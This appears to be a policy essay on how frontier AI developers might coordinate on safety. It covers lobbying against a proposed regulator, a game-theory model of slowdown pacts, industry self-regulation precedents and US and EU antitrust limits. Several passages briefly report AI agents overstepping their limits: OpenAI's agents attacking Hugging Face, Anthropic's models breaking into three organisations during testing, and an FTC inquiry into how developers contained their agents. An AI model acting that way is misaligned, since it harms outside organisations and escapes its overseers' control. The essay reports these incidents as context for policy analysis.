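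The draft executive order had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, which relies on two people who had seen a draft. Mint and others still described the proposal as under review in early September. Officials may have kept discussing the idea after work on the order stopped.

The fullest account appeared in The Wall Street Journal on 17 September. Hindustan Times reprinted it as *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. Its unnamed sources say that Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk spoke to Trump separately, and that all three were worried about who would sit on the body and about concentrating power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump then declined to set up the body. The Journal dates these conversations to "recent weeks" and the campaign against the order to August. Duprey puts all three calls in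 the week before 17 September, which is hard to reconcile with Politico's date for Zuckerberg's call.

The Journal's sources say that the three men succeeded in stalling the plan, but Trump might have rejected it anyway. On 14 September he said that the only AI regulation America needed was a "strong and smart president". Some of his officials seem to see the calls as a problem. They told AI executives that the White House struggles to build consensus when the industry is divided and chief executives contact Trump directly.

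Musk's position is the least clear. He responded warmly to Hassabis's essay in July, and when Amodei published his own in September, Musk wrote "Dario is right". This need not contradict the reported lobbying, since Musk could think that development is too fast and still not trust an industry-funded regulator that his competitors might dominate. But Rzeczpospolita's *Zuckerberg, Musk i Huang kontra regulator AI*, citing Forbes, noted in mid-September that Musk's company had announced no plans to slow down or to work with other developers on doing so.

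### Interests on both sides

All three objectors would lose money if AI development slowed. Duprey reports that Meta expects to spend $130 billion to $145 billion on capital investment in 2026. SpaceX spent $15.8 billion of the $18.4 billion it invested in its latest quarter on computing for AI. Nvidia earned $89 billion of its $96 billion in quarterly revenue from data centres, and it profits when any developer, leading or not, trains a larger model.

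The leading developers have interests too. Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026) says that the biggest AI companies want either less regulation or a chance to shape the rules as governments write them. Both sides of this dispute have also given money to Trump's causes. The Journal reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million, while Huang contributed to the new White House ballroom and Meta made a similar pledge. Vice President JD Vance said it felt "like a bit of a Trojan horse" when so many frontier companies begged the government to regulate them. His suspicion is reasonable, but it should extend to companies that ask the government to leave them alone.

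Meta doesn't oppose every joint body. It joined the FMF and signed its information-sharing agreement. The FMF cannot delay a member's model, whereas Hassabis's regulator eventually could. Zuckerberg also writes that an industry-wide version of Meta's board reviews would be helpful. He therefore seems to object to a body that his rivals might control and that could hold up his products.

### What exclusion and inclusion do to a powerful rival

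If the founders leave Meta out of a body whose standards may one day apply to it, Meta has a strong reason to stop the body from getting legal force. Zuckerberg can also object to the president in person, which most excluded developers can't do. In August, Nolan (2026) reported complaints from smaller developers in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. These developers had much more to fear from a badly designed rule than Meta did. A founding group that worries only about rivals able to block the body would admit Meta and overlook the start-ups, although the start-ups have the better argument about costs.

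Admitting a powerful opponent also has drawbacks. If the second account of Zuckerberg's call is right, he was prepared to accept a regulator whose staff would regulate lightly. He may have had more influence over what came next, the White House Accord. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, cites an unnamed source who said that Zuckerberg began thinking about what became the accord at a state dinner the week before. Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company all signed it, but it has no legal force.

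If the three leading developers admitted the three objectors and each company had one vote, a majority would take four votes, so the objectors could defeat any rule by voting together. With seven independent members added, a majority would take seven of the thirteen votes. Neither group of companies could then pass or block a rule without independent support, which would protect Meta from its rivals and also prevent it from blocking rules with only the other objectors' help. But the outcome would then depend on who appoints the independent members, and the three executives were reportedly already worried about who would sit on the body.

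## Whether a small body can work while other developers stay outside

When some rivals reject strict rules, the founders of a coordination body can keep the rules and proceed without those rivals, or relax the rules until they join. The founders are trading coverage against depth, which is how much the rules require beyond what members would do anyway. With six developers, for example, an agreement among all of them to continue their present safety tests has full coverage but no depth. If only three agree to slow down, their agreement has depth, but it may achieve little if the others do not slow down.

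### A model of six developers

Suppose six developers each decide whether to slow down. Each one that slows loses 2.5 but makes a serious accident less likely, which is worth 1 to each of the six, including itself. A developer that slows alone gets 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, so none does. If all six slow, each gets 6 − 2.5 = 3.5.

A pact of three is stable. Each member gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. If one leaves, the other two would each get −0.5 by continuing, so they stop too, and the developer that left gets 0 instead of 0.5. But a fourth developer prefers to stay out, because it gets the full 3 outside and would get only 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 inside. The pact produces a total gain of 10.5, half of what all six could achieve together, and 9 of that goes to the outsiders.

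So far, outsiders have only enjoyed the pact's benefit. They might also speed up, perhaps because the members' customers and researchers move to them. Suppose each outsider cancels 10% of the benefit. Three members then each get 3 × 0.7 = 2.1, less than the 2.5 each gives up, so the pact collapses. It needs a fourth member, which raises each member's benefit to 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 and leaves each with a net gain of 0.7.

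| Members | Each member gets, if outsiders don't respond | Each outsider gets | Each member gets, if each outsider cancels 10% | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 | −1.3 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | −0.4 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 0.7 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 3.5 | – | 3.5 | – |

The pact of four is stable for the same reason the pact of three was, and a fifth developer again prefers to stay out. If each outsider cancels 20%, the pact needs five members, and above 50% it needs all six. Three are enough only if each outsider cancels less than about 5.6%. Nobody has measured the real figure for AI, so it is hard to justify confidence that three leading developers could slow down alone.

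The version without a response is a case of a treaty model from Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998). No world government can force countries to join a treaty, so it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no country gains by staying out or breaking its promise. In the model, the number of members is the smallest whole number above the ratio of cost to benefit. Here the ratio is 2.5, so there are three members.

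A clause that ends the pact as soon as anyone leaves would not keep all six developers in. If the clause were enforced, a developer that left would lose 3.5. But the other five could still get 2.5 each by ignoring the clause and carrying on. A developer thinking of leaving knows this, so the threat doesn't deter it. Barrett therefore counts only threats that members, as a group, would still want to carry out after someone had left.

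His most discouraging result is that wide agreements tend to last where there is least to gain from them. If slowing cost each developer 5.5, the pact would need all six, but they would gain only 3 in total. If it cost each 1.5, all six together could gain 27, but a pact of two would be stable and the total gain would be 9. *International Environmental Agreements with Emission Abatement and Adaptation choices* (2022) describes this as the main result of a large literature, which finds that stable agreements are either small or achieve very little.

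Penalties can change this. Barrett's example is the 1987 Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer, whose parties threatened to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. Nearly every country joined. In the first version of the six-developer model, a developer gives up 1.5 by joining, whatever the size of the pact, so a penalty of more than 1.5 on each outsider would bring everyone in.

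Barrett warns against applying his theory carelessly to firms. If the law allows firms to cooperate, they can sign a contract and have a court enforce it, so their agreement needn't be self-enforcing. If the law forbids it, they may be unable to negotiate openly. A pact among developers could therefore be easier or harder to sustain than his theory predicts.

The model also assumes that developers are identical, that slowing is all or nothing, and that everyone can see who has slowed. It treats each developer that slows as adding the same benefit, which may understate or overstate what a small group can achieve. If the main danger comes from the most advanced AI model, a pact between the two leading developers could remove most of it. If it comes from the least careful developer, five others could slow down without making anyone much safer.

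The fixed cost is especially doubtful. Much of what a developer loses by slowing is business that faster rivals take, so the cost should fall as more of them slow. If each developer that doesn't slow adds 0.5 to the cost, one that slows alone still loses 2.5. But once four have joined, a fifth would get 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 inside and 4 outside, so it would join, and so would the sixth.

However, this ignores the business that outsiders gain. If outsiders gain everything the members lose, the last developer outside a pact of five gets 7.5 by staying out and only 6 by joining, so it stays out. A small pact is more likely to grow by itself if outsiders gain little of the business that members lose, for example because customers are willing to wait.

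### Starting with a committed few

Founders can start with a small membership and expand it later. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) note that many international organisations begin with far fewer members than they eventually hope to include. They argue that this can be a rational strategy, because the most committed members can set demanding rules first and admit others once they are ready to accept those rules.

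Suppose five developers would accept 6, 5, 4, 2 and 1 months of testing before each release, provided the other members did the same. If the first three form a body and decide by majority, they settle on the middle preference, 5 months. If all five form it, they settle on 4. The two reluctant developers might then leave, and keeping both would mean cutting the requirement to 1 month. The first three could instead start alone with 5 months and wait for the others. Testing may become cheaper, or customers may start to ask for it, and a developer that once wanted 2 months may then accept 5.

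Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, replies that this argument depends on every member having to follow the same rule. If the body could ask for 5 months from three developers, 2 months from a fourth and 1 month from a fifth, admitting the two reluctant developers would not weaken the founders' commitments. Treaties often set different terms for different members, as the Kyoto Protocol did with limits on greenhouse gases. Gilligan also points out that the founders of the postwar trade agreement, the GATT, invited countries widely and didn't exclude any for being too protectionist.

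For some tasks, duties could differ between developers. A small company could pay less into a testing fund and file shorter reports. But a capability threshold or a list of approved auditors has to be the same for everyone to be a common standard. Limits could differ in a slowdown, but a leader that slows more than its followers loses some of its lead, which is what it feared. The trade-off therefore remains for the tasks that would restrain developers most.

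Starting small also carries the risk that the early members never admit anyone else. This risk depends on whether outsiders share the benefits. Outsiders gain from a slowdown whether or not they join, so members want them in, but they have a reason to refuse. Only members receive confidential warnings, so outsiders want to join, but members may prefer to keep them out. The members of a body that begins by exchanging warnings could therefore get used to keeping it small before they attempt anything that needs wide coverage. The FMF's slow growth may be an example.

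Members may also fear that newcomers will weaken the rules. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of world trade negotiations, notes that a body can become less effective as it grows even if a large membership did no harm at the start. Founders could reduce both problems by publishing the entry conditions and a date for the first enlargement before they know which rivals will qualify, and by deciding in advance how newcomers will vote.

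### Nuclear operators, chemical makers and bank supervisors

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, within months of the accident at the Three Mile Island plant that March. All of them joined at the start, and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it today. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other operators inspects each plant and gives it a confidential rating. INPO shares the ratings with the operators' chief executives, so one whose plant is badly run is embarrassed in front of his peers. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and has taken the ratings into account when setting premiums.

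Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its own rules after 1979. INPO's effect is also difficult to measure because every American operator was a member, so there were no nonmembers in the country to compare them with.

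Peer pressure sometimes worked only with the regulator's help. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its managers to fix the problems. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the operating company's board blaming senior management, and top executives soon left.

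The operators also had unusually good reasons to watch one another. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against every plant. Under federal law, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance will pay, the owners of all the other reactors also have to contribute. And most utilities were then regional monopolies, so an operator could teach another how to run a reactor safely without losing customers to it.

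Chemical companies had a similar fear after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Jean Bélanger, president of the Canadian producers' association, said in a speech quoted in *Voluntary Codes*, "We will all be tarred by the same brush". His association's members had more than 90% of Canada's chemical manufacturing capacity. The American association started its version of the Canadian programme, Responsible Care, in 1989, according to *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004). The American association made the programme's safety and environmental codes a condition of membership but at first had no real penalty for ignoring them.

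King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members' plants with those of non-members between 1987 and 1996. They measured each plant's toxic emissions against those of plants of similar size in the same line of business. Heavier polluters were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members after the programme began. Companies chose whether to join, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap, but the result does not support the claim that membership made companies cleaner.

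King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. One reason is adverse selection, in which the firms with the worst records join because they gain most from the group's good name. A firm can then put the programme's logo on its letterhead and change very little. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a manager at Georgia-Pacific, a member company, said that the company believed in the programme's goals but could not give specifics about its compliance.

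In 2002 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, began requiring members to adopt a management system and have outside auditors certify it, so members could no longer rely only on their own word. But a certificate shows only that a company has procedures for managing its emissions, and doesn't show that it has cut them.

Evidence that certification worked is harder to find than evidence that the earlier version didn't. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Environmental Performance By The Numbers* reports that members cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% and greenhouse gas intensity by 14%. King and Lenox asked whether members improved faster than the rest of the industry, but these headline figures don't show this because they leave out non-members.

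Banking is the best test of whether a coordination body can start small and still work. Central bankers from the main industrial countries set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in 1974. In 1988 it agreed that internationally active banks should hold capital, the money that absorbs losses, worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. More than 100 countries eventually adopted that standard, although most had no seat on the committee. In 2009 the committee grew from 13 members to 27, adding countries such as Brazil, China and India. The next year the larger committee agreed to raise the minimum for the best-quality capital from 2% to 4.5%, with a further buffer of 2.5%.

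The enlargement didn't prevent deeper rules, which fits the advice of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom. But the financial crisis of 2008 had made almost every government want stronger banks, so the larger membership may have made little difference. The committee had also spent 35 years as a small group, and it expanded soon after leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, called for wider membership of such bodies. Without the crisis, the newcomers might have waited much longer to join.

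The committee's members are also public authorities that can impose the standards on their own banks. Even so, several have delayed parts of the later rules or applied them in a weaker form. A group of AI companies would have no such authority, even over its own members.

### A hundred signatures and no binding duties

On 27 August 2026 more than 100 organisations published an open letter about the threat of cyberattacks that use AI. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, along with General Motors, Mastercard, Uber and several banks. Hugging Face also signed, six weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked it. Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, the three companies that had objected to a FINRA for AI, are not on the list.

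The signatories want frontier developers to provide "responsible model access, significant funding, training, and hands-on support", and to improve their testing. They also ask governments to share intelligence and coordinate their defences. But the letter gives no funding amounts, as The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026) notes, and signing it created no binding duty, so a developer could do almost nothing and still claim to support it.

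The number and variety of the signatories do not seem to explain this, because the frontier developers could have promised a specific sum themselves without requiring anything of Uber or Mastercard. Kumari points out in *Another AI open letter arrives, but this one is different* that the letter sets out separate tasks for each type of organisation, which is the kind of arrangement Gilligan has in mind.

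Small groups have avoided binding duties too. The White House Accord includes only six companies and has no legal force, but FINRA binds more than 3,000 firms, and every American nuclear operator accepts INPO's inspections. So the letter's broad support probably explains some of its vagueness but little of its lack of obligations. An open letter is a quick way to show agreement, and nobody had set up an organisation that could check what the signatories did next.

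A smaller group with many of the same companies has gone further on one task. In Project Glasswing, Kumari writes, Anthropic works with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others to find and repair weaknesses in important software. The project is easier to organise because this practical work also protects the participants' own products. It is therefore a good model for sharing defensive work, but a poor one for a slowdown, which requires each developer to give something up.

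### Which conditions hold for AI developers

Members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) shared the cost of one another's accidents and could inspect one another's plants. Poor performers faced real penalties, and the list of operators changed slowly. AI developers have none of these advantages in full.

What frontier AI developers share is mostly a reputation, not legal liability. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic found that its own models had broken into three organisations during testing, and much of the public may not distinguish Anthropic from OpenAI. But no law like the nuclear insurance law would make Anthropic pay for damage by OpenAI's agents, and an accident at one company could even send customers to another. A common insurance fund would give each developer a stronger reason to care about its rivals' testing, but only if the careless developers joined.

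The conduct that matters most for a slowdown is also hard to observe. King and Lenox could compare chemical plants because American law requires many of them to report their toxic releases. Outsiders have no comparable record of how a developer trains its next model. A pact would need evaluators embedded at every member, and those evaluators still could not observe a developer that refused to admit them.

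A small body would have few sanctions to use against developers outside it. Members could stop sharing warnings with a developer that sped up, but this would make its models more dangerous, and the members would suffer from any accident along with everyone else. By Barrett's test, they might therefore not carry out the threat. Cloud companies and chip makers have more power over a developer, since it can't train a large model without computers. But a joint decision by rivals to cut off its supply would raise problems under competition law, and the suppliers would lose a customer. Pressure from large buyers and insurers would be easier to arrange, but only if they came to think unaudited models were a risk to them.

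The list of developers is the part most likely to change. A new AI company can approach the frontier much faster than a new nuclear operator can build a reactor, which takes years and is visible to everyone. Chinese developers of open-weight models are already close enough to matter. If each outsider cancels 10% of the benefit in the model, four members out of six gain 0.7 each. A seventh developer that stays outside reduces each member's gain to 0.3, and an eighth turns it into a loss of 0.1, even if every member keeps its promise.

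The founders could slow down for six months at a time and count the outsiders again before each renewal, which would limit what members could lose if new rivals appeared. But a rival that expected the pact to end soon would have less reason to join it, and members might start preparing to race again before the six months ended.

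## What competition law allows a closed group of rivals to do

Competition law limits what rivals may agree to, even in a six-month pact. A closed body runs two legal risks. Its members may jointly decide something that each should decide alone, such as when to release a model, or they may keep a rival out of something it needs. Opening the membership reduces only the second risk. If all six developers in the earlier model agreed to slow down, they would be restricting output even though they excluded nobody.

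### Agreements to hold back

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts apply it in two ways. Under the per se rule, agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output are illegal regardless of the reasons for them. Under the rule of reason, which governs most cases, the plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants can then show that it also helps competition, but the plaintiff still wins if the defendants could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

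Felstead thinks most safety cooperation would probably be lawful under the rule of reason, including exchanges of incident reports and joint attempts to find faults in models. A joint pause is riskier. He examines four versions from a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, who proposed that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the others should also stop work on similar models.

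| Version | What makes developers pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Little, if there is no express or implied agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the developers | Considerable; a court may apply the per se rule |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, who tells all of them when a model fails | Still real, but an independent auditor and objective tests would help the developers argue for the rule of reason |
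| Legal requirement | A law or regulation | None for obeying it |

The argument for the mutual auditor relies on an analogy with sport. In 1984 the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football, because teams can't play one another without agreeing on some rules, but it still struck the limits down. AI developers have a weaker claim to the rule of reason, since they already sell models without such an agreement.

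An agreement to pause might also be unlawful under the rule of reason. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because defendants can't use the rule of reason to argue that competition itself is bad for the public. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites the case as a reason not to let agencies or courts weigh safety against competition at all.

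Developers could still argue that a pause improves their products, because customers want agents they can trust. But that argument leaves out harm to non-customers such as Hugging Face, and a court following the engineers' case might be unable to weigh such harm. Competition law therefore seems least able to take account of harm to third parties, which is the best reason developers have to coordinate.

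European law is no more lenient toward a slowdown. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty lists agreements that limit "technical development" alongside those that limit production. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission accepted some of their other technical cooperation, such as a common design for the tank's filler neck. A safety standard that members may exceed is therefore much easier to defend than one that stops them from going further, which a slowdown has to do, at least in capabilities.

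Sharing information is safer, provided the members leave out prices, release dates and product plans. Of the subjects in the FMF's agreement, "capabilities of concern" is the riskiest to share, because a warning about an unreleased model also reveals what its developer will soon be able to sell. Felstead notes a similar problem with giving competitors access to unreleased models. The members could limit these warnings to safety staff who don't help plan products.

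### Whom a group may keep out

The leading American case on closed membership involved the Associated Press (AP), a cooperative of more than 1,200 newspapers that shared their news and promised not to supply it to non-members. AP's board could admit an applicant without an entry fee if it competed with no existing member. But if a competing member objected, the applicant had to win a majority vote of the members and pay 10% of everything AP had collected since 1900 from the applicant's competitors in its city. The *Chicago Sun*, a new rival of the *Chicago Tribune*, failed to get in.

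In 1945, in *Associated Press v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that these rules broke the Sherman Act, even though a newspaper could buy news from other agencies. AP did not have to admit every applicant and could keep other conditions of membership, but its members could no longer treat competition with a member as a reason to reject an applicant.

The Supreme Court was more tolerant forty years later, in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). Northwest was a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops. In 1978 its members expelled one of them, Pacific Stationery, without giving a reason, notice or a hearing. Pacific argued that this was a group boycott, in which competitors jointly refuse to deal with another firm, and was therefore per se illegal. The Court declined to apply the per se rule, even though Pacific had received no hearing. It reasoned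 that a cooperative needs membership rules and that expelling a member does not usually harm competition. The per se rule would apply only if the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something that firms need in order to compete.

*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned an organisation with open membership. The National Fire Protection Association had more than 30,000 members and published a model electrical code that many American states and cities adopted as law. A maker of plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, proposed that the code allow its product. An expert panel approved the proposal, which then needed a majority at the association's 1980 annual meeting. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, and others in the steel industry recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. They paid the recruits'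 costs and directed them at the meeting with walkie-talkies and hand signals. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

A jury applying the rule of reason awarded $3.8 million in damages, which the law triples. Allied argued that it was immune because American companies may lobby the government together even if they want to hurt a rival. The Supreme Court disagreed because the association was a private body whose members included firms with a financial interest in the outcome, and it had no official authority, even though legislators often copied its code. The Court accepted that private standards can benefit competition, but only if the procedure prevents members with a financial interest from biasing them.

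The standards organisation can be liable too. Volunteers at the American Society of Mechanical Engineers who had ties to one manufacturer used the society's name to suggest that a competitor's boiler safety device was dangerous. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable, although it had not approved their conduct and gained nothing from it.

These cases are fairly reassuring for a body like the FMF. Its published criteria concern capability, safety practices and contribution, and none of them lets a member object to an applicant for being a competitor. A start-up can also build and sell a model without the FMF's warnings, so a court would probably judge a refusal under the rule of reason. The FMF's position would be worse if meeting minutes showed that members had rejected a start-up for fear of losing customers to it, or if members promised, as AP's did, not to share their own warnings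 with anyone outside.

A body like SAFA would face greater legal risk, especially if it succeeded. With no law behind it, its standards would depend on large customers and insurers refusing to deal with unaudited developers. If they did refuse, developers would need a SAFA certificate to compete, and under *Northwest* courts could then apply the per se rule. The founders could reduce this risk by certifying non-members on the same terms as themselves, since a developer may need the certificate but not a seat. If the founders jointly persuaded cloud companies to cut off a developer that had stayed outside, they would come close to the kind of boycott that courts condemn most readily.

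*Allied Tube* matters most for the capability threshold. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would set a rule for open-weight developers whose products compete with their own, much as the steel companies voted on plastic conduit. Even if they wrote the threshold honestly, they could have trouble proving it. The founders would need to limit how many votes any one interest could cast. Opening the meeting to everyone would not be enough, because the association's meeting in *Allied Tube* was open too.

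The White House's request that the three companies agree on standards first would not protect them either. In a 1940 case against oil companies, the Supreme Court held that officials could not make an agreement legal by tacitly approving it, which would take an act of Congress.

### What openness earns

The US government prefers to use privately written standards where it can, but it has views on how people should write them. The White House budget office sets out five criteria for a "voluntary consensus" standards body in Circular A-119:

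- Openness means that interested parties can take part on non-discriminatory terms.
- Balance means that a broad range of parties is involved and no single interest dominates the decisions.
- Due process includes published procedures, notice of meetings, enough time to study drafts and a fair way to resolve disagreements.
- An appeals process lets someone impartial hear procedural complaints.
- Consensus means general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, after the body has considered objections fairly.

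The FMF's jailbreak scale meets part of the third criterion, because outsiders can see the draft and have months to comment. But the process is poorly balanced, since everyone who decides works for a frontier developer. An agency may still use such a standard if nothing better is available, so failing the test matters little for the FMF as long as its standards are only advice. It would matter more for SAFA if its founders hoped that Congress or a federal agency would later adopt their standards.

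Meeting the criteria brings a modest legal benefit. Under a 2004 statute, courts judge a standards organisation's standards work by the rule of reason, and the organisation pays only actual rather than triple damages if it notifies the antitrust agencies in time. The statute defines such an organisation by the same five criteria, so a closed SAFA would not qualify. The definition also expressly excludes the participating companies, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would still be liable for triple damages even if an open SAFA gained this protection. Felstead suggests exploring whether a mutual auditor could count as a standards body under this law. If so, it would be better protected than the developers that paused on its instructions.

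The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors offer a broader safe harbour for standards. A standard normally doesn't restrict competition if participation is unrestricted, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and everyone can use the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. An agreement that misses one of these conditions is not automatically illegal, but the Commission will look at its actual effects. If SAFA's members had to follow its rules, it would fall outside this safe harbour even with open membership.

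The Commission also accepts that restricted participation may be harmless if the standard would otherwise be unlikely to exist, for example where a few firms work alone for a limited time to make quick progress and competitors can join at the major milestones. Keeping outsiders informed and consulting them during the work can remove or lessen the harm from excluding them. The three companies could therefore draft SAFA's first standards alone and have a reasonable defence in Europe, so long as Meta and the open-weight developers saw the capability threshold before it was final. This arrangement is close to the consultative body described earlier, and the Commission's guidelines are the clearest legal support for it.

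### Exemptions and guidance that scholars have proposed

An early study of the problem, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield's *AI & Antitrust: Reconciling Tensions Between Competition Law and Cooperative AI Development* (2021), concentrates on EU law. Lawyers have since taken an interest in promises such as the one in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. Felstead points out that a company can stop competing on its own but can hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, so carrying out the promise could create an illegal agreement.

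Felstead proposes two changes to American statutes. The first would amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. Under that act, courts already judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and ventures that file a notification are liable only for actual losses. The act covers joint testing but excludes agreements that restrict what members sell. Felstead would add an exception for pauses linked to a specific danger, if the developers agreed on them through a transparent, time-limited process that was open to review.

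The second would exempt information sharing, on the model of a 2015 law that let companies exchange warnings about cyberattacks. The Law Reform Institute has drafted such a bill for information or assistance "relating to a frontier model risk". It would let the antitrust agencies ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct even if the exemption covered it. Felstead's account mentions no condition on who may receive the information. Without one, three companies that shared warnings only among themselves would get the same protection as three that shared them with every developer.

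Congress is slow, so Felstead also looks at what the antitrust agencies could do without it. From 2000 until December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors, with "safety zones" in which they would normally not challenge firms. One zone covered groups with no more than 20% of a market. Another covered research ventures that left at least three independent efforts able to take their place. Felstead doubts that these limits would help frontier developers. They would also discourage wide membership. If there were six comparable developers, three could work together within the research zone because three would remain outside the group, but adding a fourth would leave only two and disqualify it.

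A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The department may reply that it doesn't currently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it won't state its intentions. Felstead thinks the third answer may be what puts developers off asking, because they would draw attention to their plan and learn nothing. Even after a favourable letter, the department could later decide to sue.

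He says little about exclusion and instead analyses four other dangers, which are limits on output, price fixing, market division and sharing sensitive information. A safe harbour based only on his proposals might therefore leave a rejected applicant without a remedy, or leave the members open to a lawsuit from that applicant. Mondaq's legal analysis, *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, partly addresses exclusion. It advises companies to define the collaboration narrowly, keep making their own decisions, adopt rules on participation and governance, and consider whom the arrangement might shut out.

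### The position in 2026

The agencies opened an inquiry into replacement guidelines in February 2026 and took comments until May, but had issued nothing by July, according to AI Central's newsletter commentary *The “Safety” Cartel*. In April an interviewer asked Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, about the work that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were doing together against Chinese copying. "It's certainly something that we monitor in the AI space", he replied in Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). He was open to new approaches but wanted to keep cracking down on unlawful collaboration. He didn't say that the three companies' work was unlawful.

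In September Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded on 15 September without naming Anthropic. Speaking for himself, he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, also objected to a few companies writing the rules under the protection of a waiver.

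Ferguson has a point about combining regulation with an exemption. Regulation can make it harder for new firms to enter, and an exemption can let existing ones stop competing, so customers could lose both protections at once. He had also said in August that competition among model developers was "pretty ferocious", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Someone who thinks the market is working well has more reason to see a joint slowdown as a loss. But his objection is much weaker against a waiver that covers only warnings about dangerous faults, because sharing those warnings would hardly protect existing firms from new competitors.

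OpenAI's Chris Lehane said his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to discuss it. Two days after Ferguson spoke, Stanley Woodward, who now heads the antitrust division, said any frontier developer with a concern could have a meeting, but none had asked for one. Woodward was considering whether to update a 2014 statement that allows companies to share technical information about cyberattacks, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report.

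*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October, AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. This is consistent with Lehane's statement, which was about conversations. Companies can discuss safety under existing law and still need Congress to act before they agree to slow down.

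Former officials drew a similar line. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, said legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, thought existing laws were enough to deal with dangerous products. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller also sees more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Most of the experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance. One warned of industries' long history of "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Agreement among people who disagree about so much else is good evidence that an FMF-style channel for warnings is lawful. None of them gave a similar assurance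 about a joint slowdown.

The FTC is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, which became public on 30 September. AI Central reports that the investigation concerns how the developers contained their agents and what they disclosed about incidents, and that the agency also planned to demand evidence from METR. If that report is right, the investigation is not about coordination, and its result would not show whether SAFA is legal. It may still make companies more careful about what they write to one another.

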